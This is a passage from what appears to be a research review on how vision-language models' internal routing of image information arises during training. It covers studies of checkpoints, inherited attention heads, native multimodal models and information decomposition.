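In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the names with random strings so that the model could not draw on what it already knew. Then they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from the model's internal vectors which set a name came from. The probes could separate names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names not used to train the probes. After 30 more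 passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the model learned from mixed data from the start, the probes did no better than chance, so the signal came from the order of training.

A finished model therefore does hold some information about its past. But the probes were trained on labels, and writing those labels required knowing which names came first. The signal is also ambiguous. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an old set again, that set moved to the "recent" end of the scale. Training on a set for fifteen passes instead of five moved it in the same direction, so a position near that end could mean that the set came late in training or was repeated many times.

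They mention a possible way around the missing labels. The scale pointed in roughly the same direction in separate runs, and the difference between the last two sets was enough to put the earlier four in order. Someone who can fine-tune a finished model might therefore add new stages in a known order and use them to recover something about the order of the original training data. They left this for future work. Even if this worked, it would date only the data, and a route could have formed long after the data that made it possible.

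More generally, a trace is evidence about history only for someone who knows which histories tend to leave it:

$$P(\text{history} \mid \text{weights}) \;\propto\; P(\text{weights} \mid \text{history}) \, P(\text{history}).$$

To estimate the first factor on the right, researchers have to train models with known histories or have a theory of training good enough to replace those runs. Inferring a model's history from its finished weights would therefore still depend on training-time analysis, although researchers might need to do that analysis only once for many models.

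### Three possible pasts for the fallback pathway

When a VLM names an object, the question tokens contain enough information to produce the answer, but the model normally gets the answer from the image tokens. At least three different training histories would produce this arrangement.

The fallback could be left over from early training. The model may have first named objects through the question's words, then switched to the direct pathway once that became more accurate. If nothing later in training penalized the old links, they would have stayed.

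Text-only pretraining is another possible origin of the pathway. A language model is trained to predict the next token at every position in a document, so it learns to gather useful information from earlier tokens at every position, including those in the middle of a question. When image tokens are first added to the sequence, the question tokens may gather information from them in the same way, even though no image-text example has trained the model to do so.

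Training on images may instead have favoured the links because they reduce the error on other questions. If the model answers questions about spatial relations best when the question's tokens encode the objects, gradient descent will strengthen the heads that put this information in those tokens. The back-up for recognition would then be a side effect.

All three histories fit the patching and knockout results of Salazar and colleagues, but they differ in what earlier checkpoints should look like. The leftover history implies that recognition once depended on the question's tokens, while the other two don't require this.

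A similar question came up in research on text-only models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence with the right one of two names. When the researchers disabled all the attention heads that copy the name to the output, the gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over. They guessed that these backup heads formed because of dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network at each training step, so having backups reduces the training error. They said that finding out how the backup heads arose would take more work.

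*The Hydra Effect* (2023) then reported the same kind of compensation in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for back-ups to form, though it could still have produced the ones in GPT-2. The paper calls the effect surprising because it protects the model against damage that never occurs in normal use. It leaves the cause open, but speculates that gradient descent itself might occasionally break components and so act as a natural form of dropout.

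Here an experiment on a finished model did rule out one simple account of how the model developed, but only because the researchers also knew a fact about how Chinchilla's developers had trained it. The experiment did not identify another cause.

Text pretraining seems a plausible source of the visual fallback, since back-ups are common in text-only models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found them across several model families and sizes. But the compensation was imperfect, and disabling a head still caused a small, noticeable change in the output. So even if pretraining supplied the back-ups in VLMs, we would still need to explain why they work so well for images.

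### Structures that training needs and then discards

In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay for The Gradient, Naomi Saphra compared the study of finished models to biology before evolution. For centuries, Europeans believed that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick in its nest was offering hospitality to an honoured guest, which fitted what anyone could see at the nest. After Darwin studied how such parasites evolved, the host looked more like the victim of a trick. Saphra argues that researchers who study neural networks only at the end of training risk the same kind of mistake, and that they will find it hard to tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis.

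She borrows several possibilities from biology that could also apply to visual pathways. A structure can be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and the fallback pathway may be a leftover of this kind. A structure can also depend on an earlier one, as a complex eye depends on simpler light sensing. Perhaps the model could learn which image information to send to the final token only after the question's tokens carried some visual information. Structures can compete, as smell and vision do in some animals. In the toy run that started from 0.1, $d$ grew so fast that it left little error for $ab$ to learn from. Finally, some structures are side effects with no function.

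These analogies prove little about neural networks on their own, but a study of an image classifier provides a concrete example. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked at neurons that respond mostly to one category of picture, which makes them easy to interpret. Earlier studies had removed such neurons from the early and middle layers of finished networks with little effect on accuracy, even though they seem to do the classifying. It was therefore unclear why networks have them.

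Ranadive and colleagues measured how selective each neuron was with the index

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{max}}$ is the neuron's average activity for its favourite category and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average activity for all the others. (They also add a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) A neuron that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single category scores 1. They followed this index while training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. In the early and middle layers, selectivity shot up during the first pass through the data, then fell quickly over the next few passes and levelled off.

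Next they removed neurons at different points in training. Removing the selective ones did more damage early than late. But removing random neurons did even more damage at every point, so this test alone didn't establish that selectivity had a special role.

Ranadive and colleagues changed the training itself by adding a penalty that discouraged selective neurons. Applying the penalty from the start significantly lowered the network's final accuracy, but applying it only from the fifth pass onwards left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Early selectivity seems to help the network learn, although the finished network can do without it. The researchers don't know how it helps, and a penalty applied that early could also disturb learning in other ways.

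The equivalent visual pathway would be one that gets another started during training and then falls out of use. Knocking it out in the finished model would have no effect, so a researcher might dismiss it as irrelevant.

A broad survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), takes up Saphra's argument and adds examples from language models. An ability can stay the same while the components that implement it change. Some heads that continue repeated patterns later turn into heads that represent which task the model should perform. In small models trained on artificial sequences, the ability to learn from examples in the prompt can appear and then vanish while the training error is still falling. Barez and colleagues conclude that an analysis of the last checkpoint alone risks getting the function or the origin of a structure wrong. (The survey and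 Biderman and colleagues' paper are not independent support for Saphra, since she is a co-author of both.)

### Describing a history and finding its causes

Saphra proposes repeating any analysis of a finished model on several training checkpoints. In an example from her own work, she and her co-authors had trained text classifiers many times with different random seeds, and the resulting models fell into clusters that handled new kinds of data differently. They suspected that the runs had become trapped in separate regions of the space of possible weights, but it was also possible that some runs were slower and one cluster was an earlier stage of the other. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster moved closer to the rest of it as training continued. This supported the idea that runs were trapped, though some models crossed over to the better cluster.

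The same doubt applies to VLMs. LLaVA-1.5 locates a shape in a drawing through the question's words, while Qwen3-VL reads the location from the image tokens. Perhaps training was leading the two models to different pathways, or perhaps LLaVA-1.5, which had far less training, stopped at a stage that Qwen3-VL passed through. Further tests on the two finished models could not decide between these explanations, but checkpoints from Qwen3-VL's training could help.

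Saphra says such an experiment has very little overhead. That is true if somebody has saved the checkpoints, and she points to families of language models whose developers saved them. Otherwise, a researcher has to repeat the training.

A more basic limit of checkpoints is that they cannot establish causes on their own. As Saphra herself writes, "Causal claims require interventions!" Saved copies of the toy run from 0.1 would show $d$ rising quickly and $ab$ lagging behind. $d$ may have held $ab$ back, or $ab$ may have been slow because its links started out weak. The checkpoints fit both explanations, so testing them takes further runs. With $d$ frozen at 0, $ab$ grows all the way to 1, so $d$ did hold it back. With links that start at 0.5, $ab$ ends at 0.58 despite the competition, so the weak start mattered as well.

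The best-known example in language models concerns induction heads. Given a sequence such as A B C A B, an induction head attends to the earlier A B C and makes C more likely as the next token. Barez and colleagues report that Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads form within a short window of training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models they studied. In the same window, the models become much better at using earlier text. The timing suggests that the heads cause the improvement, but some third change could have caused both.

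Disabling the heads in a finished model shows that the model needs them, but not that their formation brought the ability about. To test that, Olsson and colleagues changed when and where the mechanism could form by altering the architecture so that all of it could fit within a single layer. One-layer models then gained the ability, which they otherwise never develop, and deeper models improved earlier.

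A good series of checkpoints can establish when routes appeared and in what order, and can suggest what they developed from. To find out which data caused a route, or whether a vanished structure was necessary, researchers must change the training and compare the outcome with an unchanged run.

Even describing how a pathway changes during training takes more than running the same test on every checkpoint. Barez and colleagues point out that a model's internal vectors shift as it learns, so a probe trained on one checkpoint may fail on another even though the information is still there. A sudden jump in an overall score can also come from many heads that each change gradually. If the text-mediated pathway seems to appear suddenly between two checkpoints, there may be no single component responsible.

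### What studies of finished models contribute

Biderman and colleagues argue that training history is worth studying because fixes made without understanding fail unpredictably, so large-scale testing and later fixes are not enough, even if systems keep improving. They also dispute the view that training is too complex or too random for useful theory, pointing out that researchers can already forecast a model's overall training error from its size and computing budget.

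This reply is only partly convincing for visual pathways, since a good forecast of overall error doesn't show which route a model will use. Knowing a route's origin helps developers change the training, and it could also let them predict how the next model will route information before they build it.

Studies of finished models also do something that training studies need, which is to say what has to be explained. A team that followed recognition across checkpoints with knockouts alone might have reported that the direct pathway never formed, a mistake that patching on the finished model rules out. Barez and colleagues note that measures for tracking a mechanism through training usually come from an analysis of the finished mechanism, which researchers then apply backwards to earlier checkpoints. (This has a cost too, because a measure built around the final mechanism can miss a different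 one that came before it.)

Some claims about a model can be established without studying its training. Saphra accepts that a finished model is enough to show that certain neurons respond to a property, or that some information remains accessible. The finding that the question's tokens hold an object's identity is one such claim. The same test becomes training-time analysis when it is run on a series of checkpoints.

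Researchers can learn more about origins by comparing finished models that differ in a known way. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give 61 small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a tendency to bring up submarines in military contexts. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often, most within 6 percentage points of a reference model. They then measured how easily four interpretability methods could uncover the quirk from the model's internals.

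Large differences remained between models that behaved alike, so matching behaviour doesn't imply matching internals, and the training method can cause the difference. The ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the underlying language model and the interpretability technique. However, models were often harder to interpret when the quirk was part of the original training data than when it was added later.

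Such a comparison can go wrong in many ways, so Szablewski and colleagues used several controls. They checked that the quirks did not leak into unrelated conversations, and they excluded one set of models from the main results because the quirk was visible in its ordinary output. For the cake models, they repeated the training with three different orderings of the data to see how much the results varied by chance. Even so, they matched the behaviour by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data, so a difference between two methods may partly reflect those adjustments.

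They trained the models themselves and deliberately varied the recipe, so their study counts as training-time analysis even though they measured only finished models. It can show that a recipe makes a difference, but not when the difference arose or in what order the parts formed.

Comparisons between publicly released VLMs provide much weaker evidence. Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B differ in many parts of their design and training. Each recipe also usually has only one released model, and Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that even high-level findings can change with the random seed. Any of these differences, or chance, could explain why the two models locate shapes by different routes. To single out one difference, someone would have to train several copies of a VLM that differ only in that respect.

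## How much of the routing is inherited from the text-only language model?

An adapted model inherits a visual pathway if the attention heads that form it already did the same job on text before the model saw any images. Several studies suggest that adapted models inherit much of what they need to process images, including individual heads. It is less clear whether they inherit whole pathways, because most of these studies did not measure pathways.

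### What inheritance predicts

According to the inheritance hypothesis, the heads that carry "square" from a written description to the final token also carry it from a picture. This hypothesis leads to four predictions.

1. A VLM should be able to answer questions about images even if its language model's weights never change.
2. Two VLMs built from the same language model should use the same heads for images, even if their developers trained them on different images.
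3. A VLM should use mostly the same components for a picture and for a written description of it.
4. A model that never had a text-only stage may route visual information differently.

None of these would prove inheritance on its own. The second could hold even if text pretraining only determined which heads image training later uses. The fourth is the weakest evidence, since both kinds of training could lead to the same routes if those routes work best.

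### Frozen language models

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested the first prediction incidentally while studying how image tokens come to resemble text. They connected a CLIP vision encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model from Google, through a single matrix. They followed the usual two training steps, using caption and instruction data from the LLaVA models, but updated only the matrix in both steps.

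The resulting model works, though not very well. It scored 72.6% on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Guessing would score about 50%, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 87%. On GQA, whose questions often involve several objects and their relations, the model scored 39.6%, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5.

The model can beat guessing on POPE only if information from the image tokens reaches the final token. Its attention weights came entirely from training on text, so every link that carried this information existed before the model received its first image. The matrix still had to learn how to use these inherited links for images.

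Venhoff and colleagues then looked for the layers where image tokens start to resemble text. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept. Other researchers had already trained autoencoders for every layer of Gemma on text, so their dictionaries cover what the language model represents when it reads. If $v_i$ is the vector of image token $i$ at layer $\ell$, the average error in rewriting the $N$ image tokens is

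$$E_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert v_i - \text{SAE}_\ell(v_i)\rVert^2.$$

A large error means the text features describe the image tokens badly. They also counted how many features were active, and asked GPT-4o whether the descriptions of the three strongest features matched anything in the image. For comparison, they ran text-only versions of the same examples, with the visual information written out.

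All three measures settled at around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the image tokens did not fit the text features well, even though the matrix maps them into the same space as the model's word vectors.

Heads that learned from text should respond most reliably to image tokens that resemble text tokens. In this model, that leaves roughly the last eight layers for reading the image. The direct pathway needs only one such reading, while the text-mediated pathway needs two in sequence, which is possible in eight layers but tighter. But heads might respond to image tokens long before an autoencoder can describe those tokens. Venhoff and colleagues also did not run knockouts or patching to find out which pathway the model used.

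Experiments with a frozen language model can show that usable links existed before image training, but not that a VLM still relies on them once its language model has been trained too. In one run of the toy model from the previous section, the text-mediated route strengthened from 0.25 to 0.58 during training. A test with frozen links would have detected the initial 0.25 but not the increase.

The gap between this model and LLaVA-1.5 doesn't measure how much tuning adds either, because LLaVA-1.5 also has a larger language model, a two-layer connector and more than twice as many image tokens. Venhoff and colleagues leave models with a tuned language model to future work.

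### The same heads in related models

Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 allow a test of the second prediction because, at both 4 and 8 billion parameters, they share a language model but differ in their vision encoders and training data. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared which heads the two models use to find the right image among several.

Each test gave the model a series of photographs separated by unrelated text and asked for the caption that fits the one containing, say, a zebra. Park and colleagues measured how strongly each head attended to each photograph from the last mention of "zebra", and scored the head by how often the correct photograph received the most attention. The best heads scored 87 to 92%, while a typical head scored near the chance level of 18%.

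Of the 100 best heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, 86 were also among the 100 best in InternVL3.5-8B, at the same layer and position within the layer. The two 4B models shared 80 of their 100 best heads. Each model has 1,152 heads, so two random selections of 100 would share about nine.

This is strong evidence that the starting weights matter. The heads in a layer have no natural order, and two networks trained from different random starting points would have no reason to give head number 10 the same job. The shared language model is the obvious source of the agreement. (One oddity is that the best head also has the same position in the 4B models as in the 8B models, whose starting weights differ. That may be luck, or the two sizes of Qwen3 may have some history in common.)

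The test also covers the more doubtful half of the text-mediated pathway, the link from the question's words to the image. This link seemed to be something a text-only model would lack, yet the two VLMs formed it from nearly the same heads. We can't tell from the overlap whether those heads were already good at finding things in text or had only a small initial advantage that both kinds of image training amplified.

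Attention is also an incomplete guide to what a head does. Park and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on each head's output to see whether it identified the right image. Only 35 to 47 of the 100 best heads by attention were also among the 100 best by output. Disabling heads on both lists affected the models' answers most consistently.

*The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares VLMs with their text-only parents. Choi and colleagues scored each attention head by how much it supports answers that are faithful to the material in the prompt. In model families based on Vicuna, Qwen2.5, LLaMA2 and Mistral, these scores changed little after instruction tuning or training on images, and the heads' weights were also largely preserved. The high-scoring heads attend to the evidence relevant to the question.

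Strengthening the high-scoring heads during inference reduced how often the VLMs described objects that weren't in the picture, even when the scores came from the text-only parent. So a head's behaviour on text predicts something about its usefulness for images, as one would expect if it had kept its original function. But this result concerns single heads, and a pathway also depends on which tokens those heads connect.

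### The same task as text and as an image

The third prediction fares worse. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave VLMs the same problems as text and as images. There were five tasks:

- counting objects
- doing arithmetic
- naming the colour of an object from its place in a scene
- recalling a fact about a person or landmark
- judging the mood of a scene

For counting, the text version was a list such as "book tree book cup", and the image version showed the objects. The question was almost the same in both.

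In tests, Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B were usually more accurate on text than on images. For example, Qwen2-VL got 99.2% of sums right when they were given as text and 67.6% when they were shown in an image.

For each version of each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of components that is enough to do the task. A component was an attention head or a single neuron in a feed-forward block, at a particular position in the prompt. They estimated how much each component affected the answer, ranked them, and kept the smallest top group that was at least 80% faithful to the full model. Let $D$ be the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one. Faithfulness is then

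$$F = \frac{D_{\text{circuit}} - D_{\text{none}}}{D_{\text{full}} - D_{\text{none}}}.$$

For $D_{\text{circuit}}$, only the circuit's components run normally, and all the others get their values from a prompt with a different answer. For $D_{\text{none}}$, every component gets its value from that prompt.

Nikankin and colleagues split each circuit into the components at the image or its written equivalent, those at the question, and those at the final token. They measured how many components the text and image circuits shared, adjusting the figure so that random circuits of the same size would score zero.

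They also swapped components between circuits. In a swap at the question's positions, the model still gets the written list, but the image circuit's components replace the text circuit's at those positions only. If faithfulness remains high, the two sets of components can do the same job.

| Part of the prompt | Overlap between text and image circuits | Result of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Image or written equivalent | almost none | no better than random components |
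| Question | 12% on average | faithfulness stays high |
| Final token | 38% on average | faithfulness stays high |

The 12% overlap is evidence against inheritance. The question is worded the same in both versions, so if the heads that collect facts from a description also collected them from a picture, the two circuits should share most of their components at the question's words.

But the components used for images may come from text pretraining even if they overlap little with those used for text. Every component in Venhoff and colleagues' frozen model came from text pretraining, and this would be true even if pictures and descriptions used completely different ones. Research on backup heads found that text-only models often have several heads that can do similar work, and image tokens may activate different ones than text does. The successful swaps fit this explanation, since components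 that once processed text should still be able to do so, but they would also fit a model in which image training had built close copies of the text components.

The overlap figure also isn't a pure measure of routing. It averages attention heads and feed-forward neurons, and neurons don't move information between positions.

Gemma-3's language model learned from images during pretraining, whereas Qwen2-VL started from a text-only model, yet both showed the same general pattern of separate circuits with interchangeable components. Both features can therefore arise without a text-only stage, so neither shows that a model learned about images late.

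The study is evidence against a strong version of inheritance, in which the same heads carry a fact from a sentence and from a picture. A weaker version is still possible, in which image training reuses other heads from the text-only model.

Nikankin and colleagues also found a reason the models did worse on images. The image tokens gradually became more similar to the matching text tokens from layer to layer, but often only after tokens further along in the sequence had already drawn information from them. To correct this, they used back-patching, in which they ran the model once, saved the image tokens' vectors from a later layer, and inserted them into an earlier layer during a second run.

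Back-patching raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap with text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on factual recall to 17.8 for Pixtral on judging mood. Back-patching effectively gives the image tokens extra processing, so Nikankin and colleagues also tried it on the text versions, where the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. They chose the best pair of layers for each model and task after trying many, which probably inflates the average somewhat.

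Back-patching doesn't change the weights, so the later tokens must already have been able to make better use of the image if it had arrived in a more text-like form. Heads learned from text would behave this way, and the result agrees with the late match that Venhoff and colleagues found in their frozen model. It suggests that training on images had not fully adapted the reading heads to the tokens they normally receive. But back-patching also helped Gemma-3, so this mismatch can't come purely from text-only pretraining.

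### Models without a text-only parent

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) tests the fourth prediction by comparing adapted models with two native ones, Chameleon from Meta and Emu3 from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The version of Emu3 used was specialised in generating images, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to also answer questions about them.

In the native models, much of the image information reaches the text through a single formatting token, the end-of-image marker that follows the image tokens. Serra and colleagues showed this with two knockouts. One stopped the text after the image from attending to the marker, and the other stopped that text from attending to the image tokens. The table gives the scores for captions of MS-COCO photographs, where higher is better, and the main differences between the models.

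| Model | Text-only parent | Image encoder | Generates images | Normal score | Marker blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | none | VQ-GAN | yes | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3-8B | none | VQ-GAN | yes | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-7B | SigLIP | no | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Pixtral-ViT | no | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
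| Janus-1.3B | DeepSeek-LLM-1.3B | SigLIP | yes | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | RQ-VAE and SigLIP | yes | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

The contrast is weaker for questions about images. In Chameleon, blocking the marker lowered the score from 0.51 to 0.25, while blocking the image tokens lowered it to 0.40. In Emu3, blocking the image tokens had the larger effect, lowering the score from 0.57 to 0.42, compared with 0.48 when the marker was blocked. This may be because the marker comes before the question, so its contents can't depend on what the user asks. A general summary of the image is enough for a caption but may lack the detail needed to answer a question.

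The knockouts probably exaggerate how much the adapted models depend on direct access to the image. LLaVA-OneVision and Janus scored 0.00 on questions when the text tokens could not attend to the image tokens, although guessing would get some answers right. The knockout therefore seems to have disrupted these models in ways beyond removing the image.

Patching gave clearer results. Serra and colleagues showed the models a photograph of one animal, followed by "This animal is a", and replaced the marker's vector with one from a photograph of a second animal. Chameleon then favoured the second animal in about 90% of cases and Emu3 in about 75%. The same patch had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

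The native models therefore route images differently, but the route through the marker is neither the direct pathway nor the text-mediated one, because the scheme of Salazar and colleagues doesn't count the marker as an image token or as part of the question. The knockouts also blocked all the text positions together, so they can't show whether the final token gets the information from the marker itself or from the question's words.

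It's also uncertain whether the lack of a text-only parent is responsible. Serra and colleagues suggest that three factors act together, namely training the model to generate images, training it from scratch on both kinds of data, and using an encoder that captures local visual detail more than meaning. Training to generate images can't be enough by itself, since Janus and VILA-U generate images and have no such gate. The other two factors always occur together in this comparison, because both native models use VQ-GAN, which mainly captures local detail, and none of the adapted models reads images through it. A native model with a SigLIP-style encoder would separate the two, but the study didn't include one.

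Fine-tuning can easily change this routing. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon and Emu3 on 15,000 samples while preventing the text from attending to the marker. The models learned to send the information through other tokens, and their scores with the marker blocked approached their normal level. When fine-tuned on the same data without this restriction, the models still depended on the marker.

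An established route can evidently survive further training that doesn't discourage it, but training that does can displace it fairly quickly. If adapted models behave similarly, they would tend to keep inherited routes through instruction tuning unless the data favoured others. However, this extrapolates from two native models, and full instruction tuning is far longer than the further training they received.

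A cleaner test of text-only pretraining keeps the architecture the same and varies only how much text the model reads before its first image. Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) ran this test as part of a 300-model study, *Should VLMs Be Pre-trained with Image Data?* They took copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its text pretraining, and added a model with random weights. Each model then trained on 28 billion tokens, 10% of them from image captions, followed by four passes of instruction tuning.

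Performance on images improved the longer models trained on text alone before images were introduced, up to 80% of the full text-only training. Models given images at that point did about 2% better, on average, than those built from the finished language model. But the 0% and 100% models needed a different learning-rate schedule, so the decline after 80% may be unrelated to when images were introduced. For models that started from random weights, adding images to the training data lowered scores on both images and text. Those models had barely learned language, having trained on only 28 billion tokens in total, compared with 3.44 trillion tokens of text alone for the 80% model.

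Training on text first clearly helps, as we would expect if routing were inherited. But it would also help if text pretraining supplied only vocabulary and general knowledge, and image training built every visual route afterwards. Keh and colleagues measured benchmark performance, not routing, so their results can't separate these explanations. Patching their models could, because copies from a single text run keep the same numbering of heads. It could show whether a model first trained on images at the 20% mark routes image information through the same heads as one that started at 80%.

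## What changes when a language model is trained on images?

After text pretraining, a language model already has attention heads that can carry some information from an image. To find out what training on images adds, researchers have retrained LLaVA-1.5 and saved checkpoints, compared other VLMs before and after instruction tuning, and run instruction tuning with most layers frozen. The results agree fairly well on when a model starts to rely more on images and which layers have to change. But the experiments did not track the direct and text-mediated pathways separately, so they don't show when each one forms.

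### Which weights learn

An attention head computes the query of position $t$ and the key of image token $i$ with learned matrices,

$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i,$$

where $x_t$ and $x_i$ are the running vectors at the two positions.

The connector stage leaves both matrices as they were after text pretraining, so it can't change what a head responds to. Instruction tuning changes the matrices as well as the connector, so it can create new matches.

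| Type of training | Weights that learn | What can happen to a route |
|---|---|---|
| Connector stage | connector | existing heads begin to respond to image tokens |
| Instruction tuning | connector and language model | heads also change what they respond to and what they pass on |
| Instruction tuning of chosen layers | connector and those layers | heads in the frozen layers behave differently only if their inputs change |
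| Reinforcement training | usually the language model, sometimes other parts | the same changes as in instruction tuning, driven by rewards for the model's own answers |

Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-90B doesn't fit this table. As Palacios and colleagues describe, Meta kept the language model's own weights fixed during training on images. It added new cross-attention layers, in which text positions read the vision encoder's output. The links from text to image are in these new layers, so they can't be inherited from the text-only model.

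### Four kinds of information

The most direct evidence on timing comes from *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026). It uses partial information decomposition, which splits the information that the image and the question give about a model's answer into four parts:

$$I(\text{image}, \text{question};\ \text{answer}) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

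The left side is the mutual information, which is how much knowing the image and the question reduces uncertainty about the answer. $R$ is the information available from either input alone, $U_1$ is available only from the image, and $U_2$ only from the question. $S$, the synergy, is the information available only when the two are combined.

The table gives an invented example of each part. Every row has two equally likely answers, and the model always answers correctly, so the total is one bit.

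| Possible inputs | Where the bit belongs |
|---|---|
| A photo of a banana with "What colour is this banana?", or a photo of a strawberry with "What colour is this strawberry?" | shared, $R$ |
| A square or a circle at the top of a drawing, always with "What shape is at the top?" | image only, $U_1$ |
| A blank image, with a question about the colour of bananas or of strawberries | question only, $U_2$ |
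| A square above a circle or a circle above a square, with a question about the top or the bottom shape | synergy, $S$ |

In the last row, the drawing alone leaves the answer at fifty-fifty, and so does the question alone. Together they settle it.

Ordinary mutual information gives only three equations for the four unknown parts: $R + U_1$ for the image alone, $R + U_2$ for the question alone, and the total for both together. The fourth condition comes from a hypothetical case that keeps the image's relationship to the answer and the question's relationship to the answer, but rearranges everything else to make the total information as small as possible. Synergy is the amount by which the real total exceeds this minimum. In the last row of the table, neither input alone predicts the answer, so the minimum is zero and the whole bit is synergy.

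Xiu and colleagues applied this to multiple-choice questions. They ran each model with both inputs intact, then with the question's vectors replaced by random noise, then with the image's vectors replaced by noise. They then used small neural networks to estimate the four parts from the predictions. The calculation uses the model's own probabilities, not the correct answers, so it describes what the model relies on even when its answer is wrong.

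The measure partly tracks reliance on images. Across 26 finished models, those with more synergy tended to lose more accuracy when Xiu and colleagues removed the image. The rank correlation was 0.81 on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and 0.74 on POPE's questions about objects. It was only 0.46 and 0.40 on two benchmarks where models depended more on language.

### LLaVA-1.5 across eight checkpoints

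Xiu and colleagues then repeated the training of LLaVA-1.5 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, using the original data and settings. They saved four evenly spaced checkpoints in each of the two stages and tested every checkpoint on MMBench and on PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions.

All four parts stayed close to zero throughout the connector stage. Once instruction tuning began, synergy and question-only information rose markedly and kept rising. Synergy became the largest part in the 7B model. In the 13B model, question-only information grew much more and ended up far larger than synergy. Xiu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning is the key stage in which the model learns to combine images and text.

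Because the attention weights were frozen in the connector stage, the low values there can only mean that training the connector did not make the answers depend on the image in this test. Question-only information was also close to zero, which is odd. The language model at this stage is still Vicuna, with its text training intact, so one would expect its guesses to depend on the question at least a little.

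The way Xiu and colleagues handle uncertain outputs may explain this. They add up the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options, and if the total is below 0.3, they replace the prediction with a uniform distribution, such as 25% for each of four options. This prevents them from reading meaning into tiny probabilities. But if a checkpoint tends to start its reply with "The image shows" when the prompt asks for a single letter, the letters receive little probability and the prediction becomes uniform, whatever the image and the question contain. If this happens for nearly every question, all four parts are zero even if the model has understood the picture.

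Xiu and colleagues test thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in their appendix. The results barely change, and the largest shift is a fall in synergy from 0.630 to 0.606 for one model. But all four models tested had finished training. Such models usually reply with a letter when asked, though Xiu and colleagues mention that some older ones tend to reply in free text. The test doesn't cover the connector-stage checkpoints, where the threshold is most likely to matter.

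Venhoff and colleagues built a model with a frozen language model that did better than guessing on POPE, which is separate evidence that a frozen language model can use images. But its connector was also trained on instruction data, so the result doesn't show what the connector stage achieves by itself. The safest reading is that the connector stage of LLaVA-1.5 doesn't produce a model that answers multiple-choice questions from images. It is uncertain how much visual information reaches the final token by the end of that stage.

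The increase during instruction tuning is more convincing. Learning to reply with a letter could explain a jump at the start, but a model should learn that quickly, and synergy kept growing at later checkpoints. Some of this later growth might come from the model becoming more confident. In the example with the two shapes, a model that always ranks the right shape first has 100% accuracy, but synergy is only 0.03 bits if it gives that shape a probability of 60%, and 0.53 bits if it gives it 90%.

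The difference between the two model sizes is weaker evidence because it comes from one training run per size, and Xiu and colleagues' own comparison of finished models doesn't show that larger models generally rely more on the question. In the LLaVA-OneVision family, for instance, the share of question-only information fell and the share of synergy rose as model size increased from 0.5 to 7 to 72 billion parameters.

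More question-only information also does not necessarily mean that the 13B model uses images less. Palacios and colleagues tested the public versions of both LLaVA-1.5 models with and without the image. On the English version of MMBench, the image raised the 7B model's score from 19.5 to 64.5 and the 13B model's from 22.2 to 67.9, a gain of about 45 points for each. The larger model may be more confident in its guesses when it has only the question.

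### Synergy does not identify the route

A high synergy value could come from either pathway. In the two-shapes example, the inputs and answers are the same whichever pathway carries "square", so synergy is one bit in both cases. The calculation uses only an average of the image's vectors, an average of the question's vectors and the final prediction, so it contains no information about which positions read from which.

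In this test, "synergy" covers almost any use of the image, not just a deep mixing of image and text. The model has to answer with a letter, which means nothing without the options listed in the question. The image alone therefore gives little information about the correct letter, even if the question only asks the model to name an object. In one worked example from Xiu and colleagues, all four models assigned 25% to every option when they had only the image. Synergy here would probably include both the object recognition that Salazar and colleagues traced to the direct pathway and the spatial relations they traced to the text-mediated one.

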